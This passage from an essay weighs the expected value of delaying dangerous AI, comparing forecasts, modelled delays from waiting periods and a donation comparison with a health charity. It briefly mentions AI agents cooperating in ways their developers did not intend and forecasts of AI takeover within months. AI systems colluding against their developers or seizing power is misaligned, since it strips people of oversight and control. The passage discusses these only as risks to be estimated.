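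This is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. It is much less informative about whether they would try to seize power or would succeed. Suppose a skeptic had given the first of these steps a 30% chance and now gives it 95%. If the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, the estimated chance of catastrophe roughly triples. No evidence about that first step could have raised the estimate by more than a factor of 3.3, because a probability can't exceed one.

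*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects forecasts about AI timing that people revised in November after METR reported on AI's growing ability to do AI research. Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics. These forecasts make a low risk estimate harder to defend, but experts still disagree widely, and agreement about when powerful AI will arrive would not settle how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

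None of this evidence bears much on how long humanity will last if it survives AI, or on whether it will settle other star systems. Those questions determine most of the difference between 10^10 and 10^16 lives.

### What a delay achieves

The effect of a particular action is the hardest input to estimate, even when the action is simple. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A delay at one company doesn't stop its smaller experiments or its rivals' work. If that estimate is right, assuming that dangerous AI is postponed by six weeks would overstate the effect by a factor of 14 to 21.

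Assuming that a policy delays superintelligence by its own length can also produce an underestimate. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this kind of rule into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits, probably because the wait applies to every new model and the delays add up. By these estimates, the six-week delay is about one-fifteenth as effective as the 14-day rule, although it is three times as long.

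The modelled delays are still estimates, and a flaw in the model would affect all of them. But modelling them breaks the problem into parts that people can examine, such as how much slower research becomes when it relies on a slightly older AI model. A donor who only guessed the effect on extinction risk would have no such parts to check.

*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* considers paying $500 million to postpone misaligned AI by a day. If the AI were certain to kill all 8 billion people, the extra day would be worth about 22 million years of life. The same $500 million given to the health charity would save 100,000 lives, or 5 million years of life if each person lived another 50 years. Buying the delay would therefore do more good only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 23%. This comparison leaves out any benefit from using the extra day to make AI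 safer.

The larger benefit would come from lowering the risk, but the experts disagree about how much time that would take. Amodei has argued that even another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an international agreement. If an extra year cuts the risk by ten percentage points and every day contributes equally, a delay of two and a half days cuts it by nearly 0.07 points, about 700 times the reduction claimed for the $10 million programme. If extra time helps only once it adds up to several years, the same delay achieves almost nothing.
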